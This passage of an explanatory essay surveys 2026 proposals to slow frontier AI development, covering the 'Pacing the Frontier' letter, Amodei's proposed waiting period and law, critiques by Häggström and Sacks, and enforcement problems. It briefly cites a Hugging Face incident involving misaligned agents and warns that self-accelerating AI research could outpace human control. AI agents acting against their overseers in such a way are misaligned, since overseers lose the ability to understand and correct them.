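Thresholds determine which models get scrutiny, but they don't limit how fast development goes. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop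 the tools for a slowdown, though they do not ask for an immediate one.

In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that an extra year or two of research on existing models could now greatly reduce the risk.

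Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggests the government should be able to block training or releases. He still opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

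Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of its own, of only 14 days. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, which it says gave staff time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that models would reach a dangerous level of ability six generations after rapid self-improvement starts. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because the previous model could keep helping with research during each wait.

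### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, makes the opposite complaint. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that these costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei wants both, and writes that complying with a safety law should not shield a company from liability, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

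Sacks's objection is strong against audits for everyone but weak if the rules cover only the largest training runs, since a company that can pay for 100,000 chips can pay for an audit. The objection would get stronger if regulators lowered the compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms. The waiting period is also poorly suited to protecting a market leader, because it delays whichever company has the most advanced model.

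A slowdown would also have to be enforced. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress is allowed at a time. Limits on compute are the easiest to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could easily game them. A waiting period is hard to check from outside, because a chip used to write software for a customer looks much like one used to design Anthropic's next model. Amodei therefore wants evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.

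Evaluators in American companies can't slow down a Chinese competitor. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds that the United States has enough of a lead to take precautions and can restrict China's supply of chips, and he supports three bills to do so. Export controls could hold back a rival if building AGI takes millions of chips, but they would do little if it takes only a hundred.
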